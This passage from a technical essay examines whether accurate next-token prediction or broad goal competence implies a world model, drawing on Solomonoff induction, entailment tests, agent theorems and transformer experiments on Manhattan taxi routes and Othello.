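All these methods cover only prefixes that the model writes in response to prompts its developers collected. If a user makes a strange request that none of those prompts leads to, neither stage has trained the model on it, and the model's answer depends on how it generalises.

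## Where arguments from perfect prediction assume that every prefix occurs

Several well-known arguments conclude that a system must know how the world works because it predicts or acts well. Vafa and colleagues' proposition about recovering an automaton explicitly requires correct predictions after every valid prefix. Other arguments are less explicit about this requirement, and some go from an average over text to a claim about cases the text never covers.

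### Predicting text and understanding what produced it

Sutskever gave a short version of the argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023). The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that a network has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" to predict the next token well.

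Predicting "well" could mean predicting accurately on average over the text or after every possible prefix. If it means on average, much of the claim still holds, because an optimal predictor needs all the information about reality that the writers' continuations reveal. But the keeper never looks at a lit lamp, so a predictor of the keeper needn't know what a look would show, and most people would count that knowledge as part of understanding a lamp.

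Sutskever next proposed going beyond the average by asking a capable network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. Ordinary text contains questions like this, but the answers are ordinary writers' guesses, and a network minimises its loss by reproducing them. A better answer would have to come from extrapolation, as Sutskever acknowledged. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), which is a particular problem for this proposal.

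In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry is a product of two primes followed by the primes. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

This argument doesn't need every prefix to occur, because it is about text that exists. But its practical force is limited because the loss is averaged over the whole corpus. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes with 100 digits, so a predictor that can't factor the product loses about 324 bits on the first prime. A list of a thousand entries then adds 324,000 bits to the total loss, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. A network could also avoid this loss by memorising the list, which takes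 up about 40 kilobytes. If the source keeps producing new lists, memorising old ones doesn't help, and zero excess loss requires factoring every product the source can produce. Yudkowsky is right that predicting the text is harder than anything its writers had to do, but a network can get extremely close to the lowest loss without mastering the hardest parts.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk passes for the other islander's. But when the islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks,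 the octopus has no useful reply.

The islanders had never discussed anything like this, so the octopus could have predicted all their earlier messages as well as possible and still have failed. Its failure is therefore compatible with Sutskever's claim about average prediction. Bender and Koller drew the stronger conclusion that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*), because the octopus has no access to the things the words refer to. But the message about the bear was also unfamiliar, and the story doesn't show which of these explains the failure. If the islanders had spent years exchanging advice on bears, spears and knots, an octopus that predicted those messages well could probably have sent something useful, whether or not it understood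 what it sent.

### Ideal Bayesian predictors

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction describes a predictor, M, that can learn any computable source without being told in advance which one it is. M is roughly an average of all computable sources, each weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source. No computer can calculate M exactly, so it serves as an ideal.

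Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives Solomonoff's main result for texts made of 0s and 1s:

Σₓ p(x) · [M(0|x) − p(0|x)]² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(p) + a constant.

The sum runs over prefixes of every length and multiplies each squared error by the prefix weight p(x), just as the log loss does with each divergence. Because p is one of the sources in the average, M(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵖ⁾ · p(x) for every x, up to a constant factor. M's log loss on any text, however long, therefore exceeds p's by at most about K(p) bits. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds squared differences in probability by the divergence, then proves the result.

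If a source takes 1,000 bits to describe, and we ignore the constant, the right side is about 347. Over an infinitely long text, the expected number of positions where M's probability is off by 0.1 or more is then at most 35,000. This is a strong guarantee for a predictor that starts with no information about the source. But it doesn't limit the error after any single prefix, because the weight and the squared error are each at most 1, so no single term can come near 347.

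M makes a prediction after every prefix, because for every string there is a program that prints it. If the keeper never looks at a lit lamp, the true source gives "sl" probability zero, so Bayes' rule removes the true source from the average after that prefix. M's prediction about the report then comes entirely from sources that are wrong about the keeper. The weights favour simple sources, which may or may not be right about the lamp.

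No predictor can do well on every possible sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes an adversary that always writes whichever of two symbols the predictor considers less probable. The resulting sequence is deterministic, yet the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2. Any theorem that guarantees learning must therefore restrict which sequences can occur.

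Solomonoff's bound implies that M's predictions converge to the source's with probability 1, but they can still fail to converge on individual sequences. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik study Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every effective test of randomness and together have probability 1. They construct a version of Solomonoff's predictor and a Martin-Löf random sequence of fair coin flips on which its predictions don't converge to 1/2. This is consistent with the bound because any single infinite sequence of flips has probability zero.

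Relative errors on rare tokens can also remain large. In another example from the same paper, the source outputs 1 at position n with probability 1/(2n³) and otherwise outputs 0, so there is a 45% chance that it never outputs a 1. As the zeros accumulate, M's probability for a 1 also goes to zero, so its absolute error becomes small. But M overestimates the true probability of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

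In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predicting the whole future, not only the next token. Let P be the true distribution over infinite texts and Q the predictor's. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q, including events that concern the entire infinite text, also has probability zero under P. If so, then with probability 1 under P, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event tends to zero as the text gets longer. Leike gives the example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true and Q is a Bayesian average that includes the true source, the probability Q gives to it tends to 1, although only finitely many ravens have been observed at any point.

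The world-model argument needs a predictor that is right about all continuations, because such a predictor can't confuse states that lead to different ones. Absolute continuity doesn't guarantee this after every prefix, since it restricts Q only where P gives positive probability. For example, a predictor could match the keeper who never looks at a lit lamp exactly, except that it expects a false report after "sl". This predictor satisfies the condition from the first token, and no amount of text from this keeper will correct it.

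Full support doesn't guarantee absolute continuity either. Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time under P, but under Q each toss is independent with a one-third chance of heads. Q gives every finite sequence a positive probability, but its predicted chance of heads stays at one third after any number of tosses. Absolute continuity fails because Q gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of two thirds, which has probability one under P. A Bayesian predictor avoids this problem if its prior gives P positive weight.

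Game theorists have found the same limit in repeated games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players' initial beliefs give some weight to the truth, they learn to predict how the game will actually go. Their beliefs about how opponents would respond to moves that nobody makes can stay wrong. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent can learn the value of its own policy but needn't learn the value of other policies. An agent that is nearly certain that departing from its policy would be disastrous may never do so, and so never learn whether it was right.

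### Entailment from an ideal language model

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen answer Bender and Koller by showing how one could infer relations between meanings from a perfect predictor's probabilities. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible world where x is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. After saying x, a speaker is equally likely to say y or repeat x in any world where y is true, and never says y in a world where it is false. The texts "xy" and "xx" are therefore equally probable if and only if x entails y.

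Real speakers try to be informative. The main theorem assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. The probability that such a speaker produces a text rises exponentially with the information it gives a listener and falls exponentially with its cost, such as its length. The test for entailment is then

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. An entailed sentence gives no new information, so only its cost matters, and the right side measures that cost by how often a speaker repeats y for no reason. If people who have said "I have a cat" are a thousand times less likely to repeat it than to stop, they should also be a thousand times less likely to add it to "I have two cats" than to stop there.

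The theorem covers every pair of sentences, so it depends on the probability of every pointless repetition. The assumed speakers give each repetition a positive probability if it is true, because an exponential is never zero, so even a useless text has some chance of appearing. A predictor with zero excess loss therefore gets all of these probabilities right.

A predictor with a very small excess loss may still get the right side of the equation badly wrong. Suppose the text "yy" has a true probability of 10⁻¹² and a model assigns it a thousandth of that. The excess loss is only about 6 × 10⁻¹² nats per text, but the right side is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Merrill and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and conclude that there is no reason to expect ordinary training to make a model estimate the probabilities of such texts well unless its inductive bias helps.

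Counting texts in a corpus doesn't solve the problem, because estimating small probabilities takes a very large corpus. According to the analysis by Merrill and colleagues, for a text z and a corpus of n texts, the error in the log of the estimated probability is at most about 1/√(δ · n · p(z)), with probability of about 1 − δ. To estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to within about 10% with 95% confidence, this bound requires 2 × 10¹³ texts. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the entailment test would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training set, for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences.

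They had some success with an artificial language that had three possible worlds and seven utterances. A simple model, which predicted each utterance from the previous two, separated entailed pairs from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. The model could estimate the probabilities of rare texts from their more common parts, so its inductive bias partly made up for the limited data.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using sentences from standard entailment datasets. On the broad datasets, the scores distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and models with lower loss generally did better. But entailed sentences tended to have higher scores, whereas the theory predicts lower ones. Only some narrower tests, such as those on "and"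 and "or", matched the theory's prediction.

The most likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. In text from six sources, between 0.24% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, whereas a Gricean speaker would write such a sentence at most about once in 20,000 sentences. Writers repeat themselves for emphasis and end with conclusions that readers could already have drawn. Errors about rare texts may also contribute, because transformers tend to copy from their context and so may overestimate p(yy). Merrill, Wu and colleagues also mention an erratum to the 2022 theorem, according to which rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can pass the test too.

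Entailment therefore affects which sentences appear together, and models learn part of this effect from ordinary text. The exact equation doesn't hold for real writers and imperfect models. To infer meanings from the probabilities, one also needs to know how people choose what to write.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from successful action instead of prediction. It considers an agent that chooses each action based on the history so far and a given goal. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

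The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must not change. The agent must be able to see the current state and to get from any state to any other. It must also act deterministically and, for every goal of depth up to n, succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

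√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof derives these estimates from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a lamp's switch works on only 70% of presses. Someone asks the agent to press it 100 times with the lamp off, turning the lamp off again after each success. The agent must also achieve one of two outcomes, either that at most r presses work or that more than r do. The two outcomes require different first actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it is betting on. An optimal agent bets on more than r when r is 50 and on at most r when r is 90. It changes its bet when r reaches 70, which shows how reliable the switch is. An imperfect agent may change a little early or late, so the estimate is less precise.

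The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| True transition probability | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.0068 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |

When a transition has a probability of 0.0001, the possible error is larger than that probability even at the greater depth. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, needn't learn such rare transitions.

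Requiring competence at every goal covers every state, just as full support covers every prefix for predictors. A text source may never produce a certain situation, but a goal can require the agent to visit any state a hundred times, and the agent can always get there because every state is reachable. The requirement also applies to each goal separately, so success at common goals can't make up for severe failure at a rare one.

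Near-optimal performance averaged over goals guarantees much less. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action. If the goals are spread evenly over them, an agent could fail every goal about one combination and still fall short of the optimum by only 1% on average, and its policy might then contain no information about that combination.

Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment of this size. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The transition probabilities extracted from the agents were still accurate on average, and their mean error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem. But the agents had learned from records of random actions. When every state is reachable, random actions have some chance of trying every action in every state, so every combination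 of state and action had positive probability in the source of the training data.

The goals also need to extend beyond the next step. To reach an immediate goal, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its policy puts no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

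*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The agent bets either that the next press of the switch fails or that the next k presses all work. If the switch fails 30% of the time, the agent bets on three working presses in a row (34%) over one failure, but on one failure over four working presses (24%). From these two choices, we can infer that the failure rate is between 27.6% and 31.8%. With bets like these, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n instead of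 1/√n.

The extended theorem even covers an agent that gets the same observation in every state, which seems too strong. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent's success depends on them even if it can't see them. The agent only needs to know which bet is better, because after its first action it can move at random until it wins or loses the bet. This works because there is no deadline, and Cifuentes suspects that the theorem could fail if slow success counted for less.

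If the goals referred only to observations, an agent that couldn't see the state could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Log loss is closer to this case, because it scores only text. The theorem therefore shows that an agent able to reach every goal in a demanding class must have a world model, but it doesn't show that training on text produces such an agent.

### How much varied text rules out

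Defenders of the argument from prediction can accept that most prefixes never occur and reply that varied text constrains a predictor far beyond the situations the text describes. Hunting stories, zoo regulations and veterinary notes all depend on how bears behave, so a predictor that modeled bears badly would make errors on many of them, even if nobody had ever written about this bear and these sticks.

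This reply can be strong, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible accounts of how the world works, and each wrong one conflicts with at least 1% of texts. A given wrong account fits 100,000 independent texts with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the expected number of wrong accounts that fit all of them is below 10⁻¹³⁵. The true account is almost certainly the only one left, and it may correctly predict what happens in many situations that none of the texts describe.

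Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove a general result about meaning that supports the same reply. Any relation between the meanings of sentences can be recovered from an ideal model's probabilities if, for any two candidate meanings, there is some text whose probability differs between them. They consider it uncontroversial that meaning influences what people say, and conclude that an ideal model encodes all such relations. The proof doesn't give a method for recovering them, and there may be no computable one.

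Both arguments depend on every wrong candidate conflicting with some of the text. A candidate that differs from the true account only after prefixes of weight zero, which people never write, conflicts with 0% of texts rather than 1%. If any function from prefixes to predictions counts as a candidate, there are always wrong candidates like this. The reply is much stronger if the candidates are general laws, because a law that is wrong about rare cases is usually wrong about some common ones too.

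For example, suppose the keeper who never looks at a lit lamp also records the electricity used at the end of each log. An optimal predictor then has to track how long the lamp was on, but the electricity figures don't determine what the keeper would write after "sl". Other logs might cover heaters, with 1 for a heater that is drawing current and 0 for one that isn't. A learner that applies the same rule to lamps will predict the right report, but one that makes an exception for lit lamps has the same loss. Only an inductive bias, such as a preference for simpler rules, can exclude the exception.

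## Experiments in worlds whose states are known

Researchers need experiments to find out whether training produces a predictor with general rules or one with exceptions. Small artificial worlds are good places to run them, because the researchers know every state and choose the behaviour that produces the text. The best-known example is Vafa and colleagues' study of Manhattan's streets. Its main conclusion has been in dispute since September 2026, when a second group published an analysis of the internal workings of one of its models.

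### Compression and distinction scores

Vafa and colleagues compare the continuations a model can generate after two prefixes with the continuations the world allows. The Myhill–Nerode boundary from state A to state B contains every continuation that is valid from A but not from B, and that would be valid from both without its last token. For the lamp, the boundary from "on" to "off" contains "l1", "wl1", "sl0" and many longer continuations. The model's boundary between two prefixes is defined the same way, but using the continuations the model can generate instead of the valid ones.

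The distinction score uses two prefixes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model can generate after the first prefix but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that truly distinguishes the states. The compression score uses two prefixes that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

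The model is considered able to generate a continuation only if it gives each token a probability above 0.01. Checking every continuation is impossible, so to test compression the researchers sample 30 complete continuations after one prefix and check whether every token also has a probability above 0.01 after the other prefix. The pair of prefixes fails if any token does not.

Both scores measure agreement with the world rather than with the source, so a predictor with zero excess loss can do badly on them. Of the three boundary continuations above, a perfect copy of the keeper who never looks at a lit lamp can generate only "sl0" after "s", so its recall is 1/3 if we stop at three tokens. Its precision is zero. For example, it can generate "sl" after "s" but not at the start of a log, although the world allows "sl" in both places. A perfect copy of the keeper who stops looking after the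 first switch also fails on compression. It can generate a look after "ww" but not after "ss", although both leave the lamp off.

### Three ways to drive through Manhattan

The map in the study has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. For the first dataset, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated the shortest route for each. For the second, they added random delays to the streets 50 times and found the shortest routes under each set of delays. The third consists of random walks of up to 100 moves, in which the driver chooses among the available exits with equal probability and the destination is where the walk ends.

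They trained a transformer on each dataset. The location probe in the table is a simple classifier that reads the current intersection from the model's internal activations.

| Training routes | Tokens of training text | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.12 billion | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
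| Shortest with delays | 1.7 billion | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models did very well on the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was almost always legal, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints. Their scores on the other measures were much lower, except for the random-walk model's distinction scores.

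The low recall of the model trained on shortest routes is largely what we should expect from its training data. A driver on the shortest route usually takes one exit and ignores the others, so even a model that copied this behaviour perfectly would reject most legal continuations. When behaviour is this selective, a model can merge states without predicting the training data less well. Low compression has a related cause. The test prefixes are random walks that end in a given state, which are seldom shortest routes, so the training source probably never produces most of them.

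In the random-walk data, every legal route of up to 100 moves has positive probability. The two prefixes in each compression test have the same length, and a random walker's future depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. A perfect predictor would therefore give identical predictions after both prefixes and score 1. The model trained on random walks scores 0.50, so it falls short of the optimum.

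Even a low error rate per turn can produce that score. If continuations average 60 turns, each pair has to pass 1,800 checks, so half the pairs would fail if the model erred on one turn in 2,600, assuming independent errors. When Vafa and colleagues tested only the single next turn, the same model's compression was 100%. The scores also depend on the cut-off. In a smaller run with a cut-off of 0.0001, the model scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on recall. With a cut-off of 0.000001, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because many illegal turns now counted as ones the model could generate.

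The random-walk dataset is also 39 times as large as the shortest-route dataset, so the kind of route is not the only difference between them. The second model is a better comparison because it has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and, over five passes through its data, trained on more tokens in total (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion). Its scores were still about as low as the first model's, which suggests that the kind of route matters more than the amount of text.

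### Detours

To test whether low scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues forced the models to take detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one or, in a harsher version, with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

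| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with delays | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest | Least probable | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with delays | Least probable | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
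| Random walks | Least probable | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A shortest route in this dataset has about 38 turns on average, so at a detour rate of 1%, about 68% of routes of that length contain no detour. The first model succeeded on 69% of its routes, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail. After a detour, the prefix has probability zero under the training distribution if the training data contain only the shortest route. The random-walk model was trained on every kind of turn and performed well until detours replaced most of its choices.

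The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The map for the random-walk model contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's errors were more than occasional mistakes by a model with a correct map.

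### Championship and random games of Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and the discs already there determine which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measures.

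Both models always produced legal games when they chose every move. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, 5% of the championship model's games were legal, compared with 97% of the other model's.

The compression test takes its boards from random games, which puts the championship model at a disadvantage because experts would rarely reach such positions. The model's low score doesn't show how well it compresses the positions that experts reach. The test prefixes resemble the synthetic-game model's training data, and that model's scores are close to what the theory predicts when every legal move has positive weight.

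### A faithful map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly complete map of Manhattan inside the same random-walk model. They computed one vector per intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits to it and subtracting the overall average. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits.

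In the model trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections met this standard, although the earlier location probe had found the right intersection 91% of the time. The probe is a trained classifier, so it can pick up information that simple averages miss. The lower figure therefore means that this model represents positions less cleanly, but the model may still have information about other intersections.

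A vector that lets researchers read the taxi's position might not affect the model's predictions. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections next to the same destination that required different last turns. When the taxi reached the first, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations and added the second's. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the turn that was right for the second intersection. In a sample of 200 cases, the model never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

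The model also represents how the streets connect. Simple probes of its activations during a ride identified the intersection each legal turn would lead to in 89.2% of cases, even at intersections the researchers had left out when fitting the probes. A separate signal represents the direction of the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal, but the share of distant destinations the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%.

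The failures come from how the model stores and uses positions. It packs about 4,500 intersection vectors mostly into 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. The signal for the taxi's true intersection is normally strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. When that signal weakens and other activity in the same dimensions grows, another intersection's vector can dominate, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's.

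This happens mainly late in a ride when the destination is still far away. In the test that the strange maps came from, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues looked at states in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These made up 0.1% of states in held-out rides from the training distribution and 5.4% of states in the test, but 57.4% of the test's illegal moves occurred in them. An illegal move was therefore about 24 times as likely in one of these states as in any other state in the test.

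The figures are consistent with how little rare states contribute to the average loss. If the model gives illegal turns a total probability of 1% in each of these states, the excess loss there is about 0.01 nats. Averaged over the training distribution, it is 0.00001 nats per token. The source produces these prefixes, so a perfect predictor would get them right, but correcting a slightly imperfect predictor's errors on them would barely reduce its average loss.

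To check their explanation, the researchers edited the activations just before illegal moves. Removing the interfering activity while keeping the true position reduced the total probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The explanation also applies to detours. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but many forced turns pushed the taxi far from its destination late in the ride.

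### Why the compression score was low

Beckmann and colleagues found that a model can fail the compression test even when it represents two prefixes as leading to the same place. They examined 146 pairs of prefixes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both prefixes encoded the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, when long continuations took the taxi into the rare states where its position signal is weak.

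In another experiment, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Moves to the destination | Compression | Illegal moves per thousand | Median length of continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 | 43 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 | 62 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 | 72 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 | 83 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 | 86 |
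| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 | 85 |

The length of the continuations explains little of the decline, although longer ones have more tokens that could fail the test. Continuations get only 37% longer between the third row and the last, which would lower the score from 0.93 to about 0.91 if the error rate per token stayed the same. The model must therefore make more errors per token when the destination is far away. Distance affects both compression and illegal moves, so the strong correlation between them across the seven rows is weaker evidence than it looks.

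The most direct test was to add the true intersection's vector to the activations after every move. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and the success rate under the harshest detours rose from 63% to 72%. In the test with distant endpoints, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Losing track of the position is therefore a cause of all three problems. But almost a third of the pairs still failed the compression test, so either the edit restores the position imperfectly or something else is also wrong.

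### Where the two studies agree and where they conflict

Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on shortest routes break down after detours, and Beckmann and colleagues found that such models have poor internal maps. Both groups found that models trained on random walks are much better, but still unreliable in situations their training data rarely include.

The two studies disagree about what the random-walk model's errors reveal. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map". By their formal definition, which concerns only the sequences a model can generate, this model has not recovered the automaton, and the later study does not change that. The strange maps also suggested that the model had learned the wrong streets, but the evidence from inside the network counts strongly against this. That evidence may also explain the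 control with mislabelled turns. If the model confuses one intersection with another, its errors follow the streets around the wrong intersection, so they distort a reconstructed map differently from random mistakes.

A predictor that has a good map but tracks its position poorly is still wrong by the world standard whenever it allows an illegal turn. Whether the fault is in the map or in the tracking matters more for choosing a fix. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on the rare states, which seems promising for a model that already has an accurate map. A model trained only on shortest routes would probably also have to learn much of the map.

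### Models that group states by their legal moves

A model could distinguish states when it predicts and still not use them when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with an inductive bias probe. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples, and look at the labels it predicts for other prefixes. They repeat this with 100 such datasets. If the model generalizes by state, two prefixes that lead to the same state should get the same label every time, while prefixes that lead to different states should agree only by chance. Each of these two properties has its own score, and a perfect score is 1.

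One test world was a line of five positions on which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put at random. The transformer's most probable next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating move sequences that lead to the same state alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that lead to different states. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, prior training on games did not improve either of the transformer's scores. Its same-state score was about 0.70 with or without that training, and its different-state score was 0.62 with it and 0.84 without it.

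Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that the models tended to group together states that have the same legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling Othello boards apart was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.62 when they didn't. All five architectures showed this gap in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the boards they produced often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

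On the line, a model that predicts well can't completely merge the three middle positions. They allow the same next moves, but the walker can move left twice from the third position and not from the second. It often moves left twice in a row, so a predictor that merged these positions would have a clearly higher loss. The grouping more plausibly means that the model represents the positions similarly, and that what it learns about one during fine-tuning spreads to the others.

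The same paper includes a transformer that predicted planetary orbits extremely accurately. After the model was fine-tuned to predict the force acting on each planet, its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that fitted them best differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One reason for caution is that a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a model can predict orbits well without representing the mass, although the force depends on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the fitted law was still wrong. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law. Predicting positions well was evidently not enough for the model to learn forces correctly.

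Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the random-walk model of Manhattan, but reached a more favourable conclusion. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to any other group's average, yet the vectors still differed enough to identify almost every intersection. They call this arrangement affordance packing, and it makes many errors harmless. When the model confuses two intersections with similar vectors, its next turn is usually legal at both, and it can often correct its position from the preceding moves.

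They also followed a smaller random-walk model through training. After 5,000 of its 300,000 steps, it predicted the exact set of legal turns at 99% of intersections, but only 40% of intersections met the standard for reading the position. By the end of training, 99.6% did. The model thus grouped intersections by their legal turns first, then developed finer distinctions within the groups.

This shows that grouping and a good map can coexist, but not that the Othello and orbit models also had good internal models that the probe missed. The probe measures what a model carries over to new tasks, and a map that works for predicting turns may not help much with those. It is also unclear whether training favours the grouping because it prevents errors or because it is an easy way to predict legal turns early on.

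### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training scores only the next token, and a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so training does not require it to summarize them in a single internal vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second objective, in which a small auxiliary network must predict the transformer's next internal vector from the current vector and the next token.

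They prove that if both objectives are met perfectly, each vector is a belief state, which contains all the information in the earlier tokens that helps predict the rest of the text. The idea behind the proof is that a vector determines the probabilities of the next token, and the vector and that token together determine the next vector, so the same step can be repeated for the rest of the text. Like other results about the source, the theorem doesn't cover prefixes of weight zero. It also allows a vector to contain more information than prediction requires, so two routes to the same place may still have different vectors.

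In multi-token prediction, an older alternative, the model predicts several future tokens at once. Teoh and colleagues compared the objectives on the random walks through Manhattan.

| Objective | Valid routes between new endpoints | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multiple tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next latent vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

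When Beckmann and colleagues tested the next-token and next-latent models with the original benchmark code, the difference in compression was smaller (0.52 against 0.56), and the two did about equally well under detours. The internal differences were clearer. Street probes were 82% accurate on the next-token model and 95% accurate on the next-latent model, and position tracking failed on 0.56% of moves in the first and 0.24% in the second.

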